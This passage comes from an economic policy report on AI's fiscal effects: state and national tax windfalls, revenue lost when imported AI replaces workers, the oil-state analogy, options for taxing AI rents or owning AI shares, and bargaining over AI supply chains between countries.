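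California's extra revenue comes mainly from personal income tax, which falls heavily on share gains and on pay in shares. Both grew quickly as technology stocks rose. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) reports a September calculation by the state Senate's Republican fiscal office that expected revenue over three budget years had risen by $53 billion since the 2025 budget. *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's lawmakers, still forecasts a $2 billion deficit for 2027-28 and much larger ones after that.

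The office thinks the stock market boom is probably a bubble and has deliberately set its revenue forecast below the recent trend. If share prices crashed in 2027, it would expect annual deficits of more than $30 billion, which the state could not cover with its reserves and borrowing. *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) puts the deficits at $35 billion a year by 2028-29. By comparison, the $53 billion of extra revenue averages less than $18 billion a year.

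Minnesota's windfall is smaller than it looks. Marsden reports that the state expects a $5.7 billion balance for its 2028-29 budget period, and that officials credit AI-related investment for the better outlook. But $5 billion of that balance is carried over from the current period, and officials expect a $1.8 billion gap in 2030-31.

Ireland depends on a few foreign companies for much of its corporation tax. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog, estimated in 2025 that three corporate groups paid nearly half of it. Microsoft paid Ireland $6.5 billion in the year to June 2026, or about $1,200 for each resident. It could end most of those payments by moving its intellectual property to another country, without closing an office. The Economic and Social Research Institute, an Irish research body, has told the government to wean itself off this revenue, though it expects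 AI investment in Ireland to continue in the near term (Brennan, 2026, *We need to be 'weaning ourselves off' corporation tax windfall*).

A few American states get steadier revenue from the electricity that data centres use. Virginia began charging operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in July 2026. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year would pay about $9.6 million, compared with the $13.5 million in permanent wages in the earlier example. This revenue doesn't depend on share prices or on where a company books its profit, but it is small, and an operator can build its next data centre in a state that charges less. Wisconsin may give up $1.5 billion in sales tax on data centres between 2024 and 2028.

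### When an imported AI service replaces a worker

When a firm replaces a worker with a foreign AI service, the government can lose more in wage taxes than it gains in profit tax. Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 a year, of which the government collects 33 in income tax and social contributions, close to the OECD average of 35.1 per cent for a single worker on average pay in 2025. If the firm replaces the worker with an AI service that costs 30, its profit rises by 70. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, the government collects 17.5 of that, so its revenue falls by 15.5.

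That assumes the firm keeps the whole saving and declares it at home. Other outcomes are just as plausible.

| Who gets the saving of 70 | New tax | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, which declares it at home | 17.5 | −15.5 |
| The firm, which books half of it in a tax haven | 8.75 | −24.25 |
| The firm's other staff, as higher pay | 23.1 | −9.9 |
| The firm's customers, as lower prices | 0 | −33 |
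| The AI company abroad, which raises its price to 100 | 0 | −33 |

The figures leave out consumption taxes, new jobs and unemployment benefits. If the customers live in the country and spend their 70 on local haircuts and building work, most of it becomes wages and the government recovers up to 23, but it recovers nothing if they live abroad.

A government's gain or loss depends most on whether displaced workers find new jobs. In the first row, the government breaks even if the worker finds a job that pays about half as much as the old one, because the tax on that job adds about 15.5. It gains if the new job pays more. If the worker instead claims a benefit of 30, the loss roughly triples to 45.5.

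If the worker finds no new job, the tax on profits would have to rise from 25 to 47 per cent to replace the lost 33. Price and Suresh (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion for the United States in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. They think corporate tax rates would need to roughly double to match the tax on labour. Their simulations vary whether displaced workers find jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. In their analysis, cheap AI would reduce American revenue, because competition removes profits that the government might have taxed.

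For an importing country the result can be the reverse. If the AI company charges 90 for a service that costs it 20 to provide, the importing country's firm saves 10, on which its government collects 2.5. The AI company makes a profit of 70, of which its home government could collect 17.5. The higher the price of AI, the more tax revenue moves from the buyer's country to the seller's.

A country's total loss depends on how much it relies on taxing work. In Britain, income tax and national insurance provide 42 per cent of government revenue, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. If AI replaced 5 per cent of all pay on the terms in the first row of the table, Britain would lose about 1 per cent of its revenue, or about 2 per cent if the saving all went abroad. Either loss would be serious, but smaller than the fall in Korea's tax receipts in an ordinary chip slump.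 The loss would be larger if AI mostly replaced well-paid people, who pay tax at higher rates. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, expects this, and cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of the hours that Americans work over the next 15 years, with lawyers, analysts and software developers among the hardest hit.

The US federal revenue at risk is the share that comes from labour, which Price and Suresh put at 84 per cent, Brookings' *Future tax policy* at about three-quarters, and Wenger at two-thirds. The highest figure counts all personal income tax, including the tax on dividends and share gains, so the lower ones are more accurate.

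### What tax receipts show so far

Tax receipts show little sign of any of this. In the eight months to May 2026, American payroll tax receipts were 5 per cent higher than a year earlier, and receipts from taxes withheld from pay were 4 per cent higher, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026). Revenue from social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 2024 in 26 of the 36 rich and middle-income countries that the OECD (2025) compared.

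That OECD figure dates from before companies widely used AI agents, and governments had also raised effective tax rates on labour, which would hide a small loss of revenue. Totals can hide losses too. Korean income tax revenue is rising partly because chipmakers and banks are paying large bonuses, and the tax on a few thousand bonuses can make up for the tax that many clerks would have paid if employers had hired them.

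American corporate tax revenue did fall, by $86 billion, or 24 per cent, in the first nine months of the fiscal year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Yet companies' pre-tax earnings rose by $1.2 trillion, or 30 per cent, in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026). Immediate deductions for data centres and other equipment probably explain much of the difference. The United States, home to the largest AI companies, finished the fiscal year with a deficit of $1.99 trillion, the biggest in five years. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) attributes the increase partly to tariff refunds and interest on the national debt.

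AI could still improve the American budget over a longer period. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate how AI would change federal debt after 30 years, assuming Congress does not change taxes or benefits. Debt is now 101 per cent of GDP, and on current policies it would reach 175 per cent.

- If productivity grows half a percentage point faster each year and everyone's income rises in proportion, debt ends up lower by 39 per cent of GDP.
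- If productivity grows a full point faster, many people lose their jobs for good and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital, debt is lower by 49 per cent of GDP.
- With the same fast growth, but with the extra income divided between capital and labour among the wealthy, debt is lower by 94 per cent of GDP.

The last two results differ because of tax rates. Dynan and colleagues assume an average federal tax rate of 25.9 per cent on the income of the richest fifth of households, but only 15 per cent on the extra capital income. The 15 per cent combines a rate of about 10 per cent on ordinary returns to new investment with 28 per cent on rents and existing assets, less an allowance for evasion.

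These estimates are more hopeful than the example of the single worker, for two somewhat doubtful reasons. First, most of the improvement comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy. In the first scenario, slower growth in pensions, defence and other programmes accounts for 30 of the 39 points, and higher revenue as a share of GDP accounts for only 2. Voters may not accept pensions that fall further and further behind wages. Second, Dynan and colleagues leave out the tax lost when existing pay turns into capital income, because they think it might be small if the displaced workers are mostly low-paid. Whether AI helps or hurts the budget may depend on whether they or Wenger are right about who loses work.

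ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, rejects the idea that AI will reduce labour's share of income or destroy the tax base. The receipts for 2026 are consistent with that view, but they would look much the same if AI were going to displace workers in a few years.

### The comparison with oil states

A larger worry is political. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Drago and Laine argue that AI could do to many countries what oil has done to some. The argument goes roughly like this:

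1. Most governments live on taxes on people's work, so they gain when citizens are healthy, educated and employed.
2. If AI does most of the work, the money comes from a few companies and data centres.
3. Schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves through higher tax receipts, and citizens can't put pressure on the government by striking or refusing to pay.
4. Governments can then neglect their citizens at little cost to themselves.

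The best-known evidence on oil is Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested three reasons. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people make fewer demands. Oil money also lets rulers afford larger security forces. Finally, oil makes a country richer without moving many people into the schools and skilled jobs where political movements often begin.

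Haber and Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because many oil producers may have been undemocratic for older reasons. So they followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether it became less democratic as it came to depend on oil or minerals. They found no general tendency towards dictatorship, and in some tests they found the opposite. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did harm democracy, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the money, but rulers could spend it once their governments took control of the oil fields.

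If Andersen and Ross are right, AI rents can produce this effect only where a government collects a lot of them. The United States is far from that point. Corporate tax of all kinds made up about 6 per cent of federal receipts in the eight months to May. Korea is closer, as companies pay 28 per cent of its 2026 tax revenue, but that share covers all companies, including banks, shipyards and supermarkets. Kuwait, by comparison, gets most of its revenue from oil.

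Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. It puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and governments aim to spend only the expected return, which they now put at 3 per cent a year. Norwegians still pay heavy taxes on their wages and purchases, so they have a stake in how the government spends the money. But Norway already had a competent civil service, free elections and broad taxes when it found oil. Its example is encouraging for Korea and Taiwan, which have all three, but is a much weaker guide to what would happen in a country that starts without them. In Korea, the rival parties in the National Assembly had to strike a deal over the new funds before they could pass the budget, which is how one hopes a democracy will handle a windfall.

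Kuwait's oil can't leave Kuwait, so a ruler can take most of the rent and the companies will stay for what remains. A technology company can move its AI profits to another country with a contract, which should worry Ireland more than Korea. A government that depends on such a company may try harder to please it than to please voters, and may still never have much money to spend on either.

The comparison with oil states may be too mild in one respect. An oil state still needs people to run its shops, hospitals, ministries and army. If AI could do most of those jobs, citizens would lose their power as workers and soldiers, which is separate from their power as taxpayers. Nothing in the labour or tax data for 2026 is close to this, so it remains an argument about much more capable systems and who would control them.

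### Countries with no windfall

In *Who are the likely winners and losers in the AI race?*, Rogoff (2026), a former chief economist of the IMF, is more concerned about the countries that only buy AI. He warns that they could face mass unemployment without windfall profits to redistribute or a surge in tax revenue to pay for support. He singles out Africa, where hundreds of millions of people have no electricity, and Latin America, where low savings and a history of debt crises make data centres hard to finance. He thinks India's outsourcing industry could be among the hardest hit.

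He is right that these countries will collect few AI rents, but the fiscal shock may be smaller than he suggests. According to the World Bank figures in an earlier section, the share of jobs at risk of automation in poorer countries is about a third of the share in rich ones. Many workers there also pay little or no income tax. The OECD calculates that a single Colombian on the average wage pays none, though it doesn't count the worker's pension and health contributions as taxes. If a Colombian firm replaces such a worker with the AI service from the example, the treasury loses nothing on the wage and gains 17.5 from the higher profit. But the pension and health funds lose the worker's contributions, and the family loses the income.

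Poorer countries rely more on corporate tax. It provides 17.3 per cent of revenue on average across 135 jurisdictions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026), but only 11.8 per cent in OECD countries, according to the Tax Foundation. The two averages may cover different years, but together they suggest a share of about a fifth outside the OECD. This reliance helps a government if local firms use AI to become more profitable and declare the profit at home. It hurts if foreign companies take those firms' customers, or if multinationals use transfer prices to book their savings from AI in other countries.

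Rogoff also mentions copper, lithium and other minerals that AI hardware needs, which could bring money to Chile, Peru, Mexico and perhaps the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He warns that mineral wealth has often been a curse. The research on oil applies directly to these countries, because the mines can't move and the state can collect the rent whether or not it taxes anyone else.

His warning fits the Philippines best. In the earlier example of the Portuguese bank and the Manila call centre, Portugal can tax the bank's saving. The Philippine government loses the tax on wages and on the call centre's profit, and has no higher profit at home to tax in return. Call-centre staff have formal jobs, so the tax office can see their income. The government would lose some of its most reliable taxpayers at the same time as they began to need its help.

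## Which taxes or ownership schemes could spread AI rents?

A government that loses wage taxes when firms switch to foreign AI could try to collect money from the AI company instead, by taxing its sales, negotiating for a share of the profit, or buying part of the company. Three questions help compare these schemes: whether they take money out of rent or make AI more expensive to use, which countries can collect the money, and how easily companies can avoid paying.

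### Taxes on sales and payments abroad

A digital services tax is a national tax on the revenue that large digital firms earn from users or customers in the country. With a 3 per cent tax, Brazil would collect $3 from the hypothetical $100 payment to an American AI company. That is 30 per cent of the company's $10 profit and 8 per cent of the whole supply chain's $37 profit. Brazil would collect the same $3 whether the company made $50 on the sale or lost $20, so the tax has little relation to rent.

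A tax based on where customers are has the advantage that any country with customers can levy it, even if the company uses a contract to move its profit elsewhere. Shifting profit to Ireland, for example, doesn't move a company's customers out of São Paulo.

Who pays the tax depends on whether the company raises its price. If the price stays at $100, the foreign company bears the $3 tax. If the company raises it to $103.09, it still receives $100 after tax, and the Brazilian firm pays the whole tax, so Brazil as a whole gains nothing. The government also loses about $1.05 in profit tax because the firm earns less.

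Online platforms have little reason to raise prices in response to such a tax. Showing one more advertisement costs almost nothing, so the price that brought in the most revenue before the tax still does when the government takes 3 per cent. The AI company, however, pays its cloud operator $45 for each sale like this one. After the tax it keeps 97 cents of each dollar, so it needs $46.39 of sales to cover that bill. If it had no close rivals, and demand fell in a straight line as the price rose, it would raise its price by half of the extra $1.39, or about 70 cents. If it and its rivals were only just breaking even, they would eventually pass on the full $3.09. The seller therefore bears most of the tax if it has rents, and otherwise the buyer does.

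The European Union is considering a tax of this kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*, reports that António Costa, the president of the European Council, revived the idea in a budget proposal on 21 November. Companies with more than €750 million of worldwide revenue and €50 million of digital revenue in the EU would pay 3 per cent on advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of user data. The European Commission expects the tax to raise about €5.9 billion a year, which implies roughly €200 billion of taxable revenue. A chatbot company would therefore owe tax on any advertising it sold but not on its subscriptions.

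CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, says online sellers, app developers and advertisers end up paying the digital taxes that France, Italy and Spain already charge. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but sellers, developers and advertisers probably do pay part of the cost. According to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026), the proposal for an EU levy does not specify how much would reach consumers through prices, and the directive is due back on the agenda in 2027. Every member state has to agree, and they never agreed on the version the Commission proposed in 2018.

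Extending such a tax to AI would not raise much yet. A 3 per cent levy on all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would bring in about $3.2 billion a year at the autumn's pace, shared among every country where they have customers. The tax would also require a definition of AI revenue, and Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that "AI-ness" is difficult to define. A company that sells office software with an AI assistant for $30 a month could report only $2 of that as AI revenue.

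Under a withholding tax, the Brazilian firm deducts part of its payment and sends it to the Brazilian tax office, so the foreign company doesn't need to file anything. A 15 per cent tax on the $100 payment would give Brazil $15, more than the company's entire profit. To keep receiving $100 after the tax, the company would have to charge $117.65. The firm would still buy at that price, since the service is worth $160 to it. If the United States let the company subtract the $15 from its American tax bill, the American government would bear up to $2.10 of the cost.

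Wossnig notes that tax treaties commonly cap withholding on royalties and dividends at rates from the low single digits to the mid-teens in percent. An AI subscription may also legally count as a service, and many treaties exempt services from withholding altogether. If the payment counts as a royalty, the company can bill through a subsidiary in a country whose treaty has a lower cap. A household that pays $20 a month for a chatbot also can't reasonably be expected to withhold tax, so a bank or card company would have to do it.

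### Taxes on tokens and data centres

Governments could also tax tokens, the units of text a model processes. The American investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, included a token tax in her plan to support displaced workers. Bramwell (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, reports that American progressives have suggested this and other ways to share the wealth of the AI boom.

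Wossnig summarises a reply to Cuban in which Dave Friedman objects that tokens don't measure value or work. Each company writes its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and can lower the count without changing the service. The count also depends on the language, so a flat charge per token could cost a Thai speaker more than an English speaker for the same question.

The fullest defence comes from Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference. They would set separate rates for different models and languages, and make cloud companies check the token counts in three stages:

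1. The cloud company compares the reported count with its own records.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount for the type of model, much as Norway has taxed oil companies on a standard price.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how its model generates text.

Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages. For now, every audit would need the third stage, which companies will resist because it exposes trade secrets.

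Friedman's other main objection is that prices fall too fast for a fixed tax per token. If a government charges $1 per million tokens when they cost $10, the tax is 10 per cent. If the price then falls 200-fold in a year, as he says it has been doing, the same tokens cost 5 cents and the tax is 2,000 per cent. The OECD's index, which adjusts for quality, fell much more slowly, by nearly 80 per cent in a little over two years, but even that would raise a 10 per cent tax to about 50 per cent.

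Irwin and colleagues avoid this problem by charging a percentage of the customer's bill, which is in effect a sales tax on AI. It makes most of the auditing unnecessary, since the tax office can read the total on the invoice. But the tax also falls along with the price, which undermines one of their arguments. They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because the token tax stays the same when a model becomes cheaper to run. That is true only if the tax is a fixed amount per token or the company keeps its price unchanged.

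Irwin and colleagues would also exempt businesses, so that the tax doesn't discourage firms from investing in AI. Brazil would therefore collect nothing on the $100 payment. It would tax households that pay for chatbots, as many countries already do by charging value-added tax on foreign digital services. Such a tax passes the second test easily but fails the first, because it raises the price of using AI whether or not the seller earns rent. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that it could exclude people who can barely afford AI, and suggest waiting until AI brings transformative growth.

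Critics also say a token tax drives customers to foreign suppliers. That is a good objection to an American tax on American laboratories, but a much weaker one if each country taxes its own customers' purchases, because all suppliers to that country then pay the same rate. However, a firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers buys no tokens, so it would avoid the tax. Irwin and colleagues call for research on an international register of advanced chips and on monitoring built into the hardware. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, objects to building an apparatus to monitor how people use AI, and a chip register used to collect a sales tax would be a long step in that direction.

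Data centres are easier to find, and their electricity use is easy to measure. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten kinds of American data-centre tax, including charges on electricity, water, property and emissions. Virginia's electricity tax adds just over 1 per cent to the yearly cost of the 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example.

Taxes on data centres make sense as payment for the costs they impose on their neighbours. In Ohio, a power company told households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres, according to Faivre and Cen. But these taxes are a poor way to capture AI rents, most of which go to the owners of models and chips. An exception is land with an unusually good grid connection, which a government could tax heavily because the land cannot move elsewhere. A country that buys AI from servers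 abroad cannot tax the data centres that supply it.

### Taxes on unusually high profits

A windfall-profits tax charges an extra rate on profit above a normal level. If the government can decide what is normal, this comes closer to taxing rent than anything discussed so far. It also gives companies less reason to raise prices. In 2026 it would fall on Nvidia and SK hynix but not on the loss-making AI laboratories.

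A tax on AI rents can still discourage investment if the government shares the gains but not the losses. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on a model that has a one-in-four chance of earning $50 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Its average profit is $2.5 billion before tax. A 50 per cent tax would take $20 billion of the $40 billion profit from a success, or $5 billion on average, so the project would no longer be worth starting. If the government also refunded half of the losses, its average take would fall to $1.25 billion and the laboratory would keep the other $1.25 billion. But few governments would want to pay $5 billion to a failed AI company.

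A windfall tax does little for Brazil, because only a country with the right to tax the profit can charge it. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes an international agreement to address this. Countries would keep their own rates for ordinary firms, but the largest and most profitable multinationals would pay a higher minimum, perhaps 25 per cent instead of the 15 per cent global minimum tax. Customer countries could also tax more of these companies' profits. The 2021 plan would have let them tax a quarter of the profit above 10 per cent of revenue, and the Windfall Trust suggests raising this gradually to as much as half. For Microsoft, that would increase the profit customer countries could tax from about $33 billion to $66 billion a year.

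The table shows what Brazil would collect from the $100 payment, assuming the seller doesn't change its price and all its sales are like this one.

| Instrument | Seller's profit is $10 | Seller's profit is $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services tax of 3% | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Withholding tax of 15% | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Brazil's 34% tax on a quarter of the profit above 10% of revenue | $0 | $3.40 |
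| Brazil's 34% tax on half of that profit | $0 | $6.80 |

Only the last two rise with the seller's profit. But a profit-based tax brings in nothing from a company that is still losing money, so a country that wants revenue from OpenAI today would have to tax its sales.

Taxing bigger profits at higher rates is less sound. A power company with $500 billion of equipment and an 8 per cent return makes $40 billion and may earn no rent. A software company with $5 billion of capital might make $10 billion, and almost all of that profit would be rent, yet it would fall into a lower tax bracket. A tax based on the rate of return would target rent better. The Windfall Trust also warns that companies would split themselves up to stay in lower brackets. Treating a group as one company would prevent this when the pieces keep the same parent, but not when they are genuinely sold to new owners.

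The Windfall Trust's ballpark estimate is that a 25 per cent minimum tax would raise at least $400 billion a year. That is probably too high now that American multinationals are exempt from much of the existing minimum. The plan needs the agreement of nearly every large economy, including the United States, and the Windfall Trust presents it as a long-term strategy. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, sees more hope in the tax treaty that governments are negotiating at the United Nations.

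### Do AI owners and AI importers need opposite taxes?

Wossnig built a simulation to find out which taxes would work in an economy that AI and robots have largely automated. The simulation contains 2,000 households, a firm, a government and the rest of the world. The firm uses people and robots for routine work, and people and AI for office work.

1. Automation follows a fixed schedule until machines can do about 95 per cent of routine tasks and 99 per cent of office tasks.
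2. Competition drives down the return on robots and servers.
3. The owner of the AI model takes a quarter of the value added in office work as a licence fee. This comes to about 13 per cent of national output, or roughly an eighth.
4. If the owner lives abroad, the firm deducts the fee from its taxable profit.

The table gives the results for a country whose AI belongs to foreigners.

| Policy | Tax revenue from capital, share of output | Foreign ownership of the country's capital |
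|---|---|---|
| No new tax | 0% | 69% |
| Tax of 15% on robot income | 1.5% | 64% |
| Levy of 10% on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| Withholding tax of 30%, paid out to citizens | 4.0% | 40% |

When the owner lives in the country where the fee is paid, the money stays there and makes wealth more unequal. The government can then use ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains, which an importing country can't apply to a foreign owner. Wossnig concludes that countries with domestic owners and importing countries need almost opposite instruments.

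Most of this result follows directly from the assumptions. A wealth tax misses the owner, who lives abroad, and corporate tax raises nothing because the firm deducts the fee and competition removes its other profits. Both points are correct, and American debates about taxing AI often overlook them. The ranking of the taxes holds when Wossnig varies the owner's share from 10 to 40 per cent, but this only tests the size of the rent, and the main doubt is whether the rent will exist.

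Wossnig thinks the rent could approach half of output if AI prices rise and AI companies replace whole firms. But Anthropic and OpenAI together still take in less than 0.1 per cent of world GDP. In another run of the model, competition from open-weight models reduces the rent to nothing. Foreign owners then don't buy up capital, but the government has no rent to tax either. Supporting open-weight models is therefore an alternative to a tax for an importing country, and is less likely to provoke retaliation from the United States.

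The foreign-ownership figures are the most striking and the least reliable. They depend on the assumption that the foreign owner can spend its income only on buying the country's assets. When Wossnig instead lets the owner take all its income home as goods, foreign ownership falls from about 70 per cent to zero, and national output is about 30 per cent lower because less is invested in the country.

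The runs in which the owner reacts to the taxes are more informative. If it supplies less AI as taxes rise, output falls to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level, though Wossnig capped this effect to keep it plausible. If the owner can record its fee in a low-tax country, the combined taxes raise 5.3 per cent of output instead of 7.6. Moving the servers abroad makes no difference because of how Wossnig defines the tax. An importing country would therefore need good rules about where a sale takes place more than it would need its own data centres.

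The levy on AI revenue also targets rents less precisely than the table suggests. A 10 per cent levy that raises 3.7 per cent of output must apply to about 37 per cent of output, of which only 13 points are rent. About two-thirds of the tax base is therefore ordinary income, even in a model that assumes a huge rent.

### Shares in AI companies

A government can also share in AI rents by owning part of the companies. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a state fund collects dividends and can vote as a shareholder wherever a company operates or moves. A fund with 5 per cent of the shares gets 5 per cent of what the company pays its owners, and customers pay no more for the product.

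Shares also have value before a company makes a profit. A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic was worth about $48 billion at the valuation of its May 2026 fundraising, while a tax on its 2025 profit would have raised nothing. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares to start a public wealth fund. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an American Equity Fund that would distribute gains from owning AI capital.

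Such funds would spread rents among Americans. Brazil can't demand shares in a company based in San Francisco, and it has few AI companies of its own. It could take shares in Brazilian firms that use AI, but that would only redistribute gains already in Brazil. An American fund might leave importing countries slightly worse off, because American citizens would then benefit directly when AI companies charged foreigners more.

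An importing country can buy foreign AI shares on the stock market, but the price includes the expected rents. Suppose investors expect a company to pay its owners $10 a year for ever and want a return of 10 per cent. The whole company then costs $100, even if all of the $10 is rent. A Brazilian fund that buys it earns an ordinary return for the risk, because the value of the rent has already gone to the people who owned the shares before investors came to expect that rent. The fund earns more only if AI proves more profitable than the market expected.

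The shares could still serve as insurance. Suppose a country earns $30 billion a year from call centres and puts $10 billion into AI shares. If AI takes half of the call-centre work and the shares triple in value, the fund is worth $30 billion. Spending 3 per cent of it a year, as Norway aims to do with its oil fund, would provide $0.9 billion, against $15 billion in lost exports. To cover the whole loss, the country would have had to buy about $167 billion of shares at the start.

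The insurance also fails if cheap open-weight models replace the call centres, which is one of the most likely cases. The workers would lose their jobs, and the AI laboratories' shares would fall too. Chip shares might do better, since running the models still takes chips, but they fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. A poor country that had borrowed dollars to buy them would now have the debt and a smaller fund.

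Shares are still worth having for countries with savings to invest, and the simplest method is to let pension funds hold a broad mix of foreign companies, which already includes Nvidia, Microsoft and TSMC. This protects only people with pensions, and in many importing countries most workers have none. If an AI company gave shares away, that would transfer rent, but the receiving country would have to offer something in return or rely on the company's generosity.

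### Promises to share extreme profits

Some researchers have suggested that companies adopt a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away part of any profit above a very high threshold. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. It doesn't raise prices, and no tax treaty is needed to send the money to any country, while none of the taxes above has both advantages.

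If the threshold were 0.1 per cent of world GDP, roughly $120 billion a year, and each company had promised a fifth of any profit above it, Nvidia would owe about $38 billion a year and SK hynix about $26 billion. These figures are based on annualised operating profit for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing, although they have been more willing than most to discuss sharing the gains. According to Saadoun, both have suggested higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI, as part of their case for its widespread adoption.

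Voluntary giving can be large even at a company that loses money. In the third quarter, Anthropic took a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, nearly two-thirds of what a worldwide 3 per cent levy on Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales would raise in a year. But the employees chose the charities, and the company has no obligation to repeat the offer.

Avoiding a windfall clause would also be easy. A company could keep its profit below the threshold by spending more, or put its next product in a new company that had not made the pledge. Trammell and Ho rank schemes by how much control they give citizens over capital. They put philanthropy last and know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A pledge would be stronger if the company's charter named the beneficiaries and gave them the right to sue. The best time to add such a clause is before a company sells shares to the public,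 a point Anthropic passed in November. Before the sale, the founders still control the company and new investors can factor the promise into the price they pay.

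## How does the location of AI rents change bargaining between countries?

A country that can't effectively tax foreign AI companies on its own has to get its share of the rents by agreement. How much it gets depends largely on what it would have if the talks failed (its outside option).

### A bargain over 100

Suppose a country with leading AI companies and a country that buys AI can share a gain of 100 if they agree on trade, tax and access to technology. Without a deal, the AI-producing country would get 40, because it has plenty of other customers, and the importing country would get 10. The deal therefore creates an extra 50. If they split that evenly, the producing country ends up with 65 and the importing country with 35. The general formula comes from the mathematician John Nash:

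a country's share = its outside option + ½ × (total gain − both outside options)

If the importing country can instead run an open-weight model on its own servers, its outside option rises from 10 to 30, even though that model is worse than the best American ones. The deal then adds only 30 to what the two countries would have without it, and the United States gets 55 while the importing country gets 45.

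The importing country gains 10 even if it signs the deal and never runs the open-weight model, so market share is a poor guide to how much Chinese models matter in bargaining. CFR cites RAND research in which American services received 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025, but customers who stay with those services may still get a better price because they could switch.

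A country can also make the other side's outside option worse. Suppose the producing country threatens tariffs that would leave the importing country at −10 instead of 10, and would cost the producing country 8. The outside options are now 32 and −10, and the split becomes 71 and 29. The producing country gains half the difference between the harm to the importing country and the cost to itself, which here is half of 12, or 6. Threatening a tariff that would cost each country 20 would gain it nothing.

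The result depends on the type of bargaining. In another standard model, the two sides take turns making offers, and a side's outside option matters only if it is worth more than that side would get from the deal. The countries in the example would then split the 100 evenly, with or without the open-weight model. Nash's version fits disputes between countries better, because those disputes often last for years and each side has to go without a deal in the meantime.

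### Earning rents and controlling supply

Ireland collects billions in tax from American technology companies, but it has nothing to withhold from them. Japan is in roughly the opposite position. According to CFR, it produces about 90 per cent of two materials that chip factories can't do without: photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits, and fluorinated polyimides, which are tough plastics. The companies that make them earn very little compared with Nvidia.

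A country loses more by withholding a supply that earns high rents. With margins like SK hynix's, South Korea would lose large profits by holding back memory chips. A country that stops selling a cheap chemical loses little, but the factories that need it may lose a great deal. So the strongest bargaining tool is often an input that earns its seller very little.

China's rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts, fit that description. In October 2025, China announced broad export controls on them. Within weeks, it agreed to suspend the controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

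| | AI rents in 2026 | Supply that others can't soon replace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Largest overall, from chip design, cloud and models | Leading processor designs, the best models, most of the world's AI computing | Needs Taiwanese factories and Chinese minerals |
| Taiwan | Large | Most of the world's most advanced chips | Relies on the United States for its security |
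| South Korea | Very large, but volatile | Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory | Would lose enormous income by withholding it |
| Netherlands | Moderate | The only machines that print the most advanced chips | The machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say over exports |
| China | Moderate | Processing of rare earths | Short of advanced chips |
| AI-importing countries | Very small | Usually none | Depend on foreign companies for the best models |

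A country's control of a supply can also weaken. TSMC is investing up to $165 billion in factories in Arizona. But CFR expects the United States to have only about 28 per cent of leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2032, so Taiwan will probably keep most of its leverage for several more years.

Japan tested its own leverage in July 2019, when it tightened export licensing to South Korea for photoresists, fluorinated polyimides and hydrogen fluoride during a political dispute. Korean chip factories kept running, partly because Japan continued to grant licences. Korean companies also found other suppliers and developed their own. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

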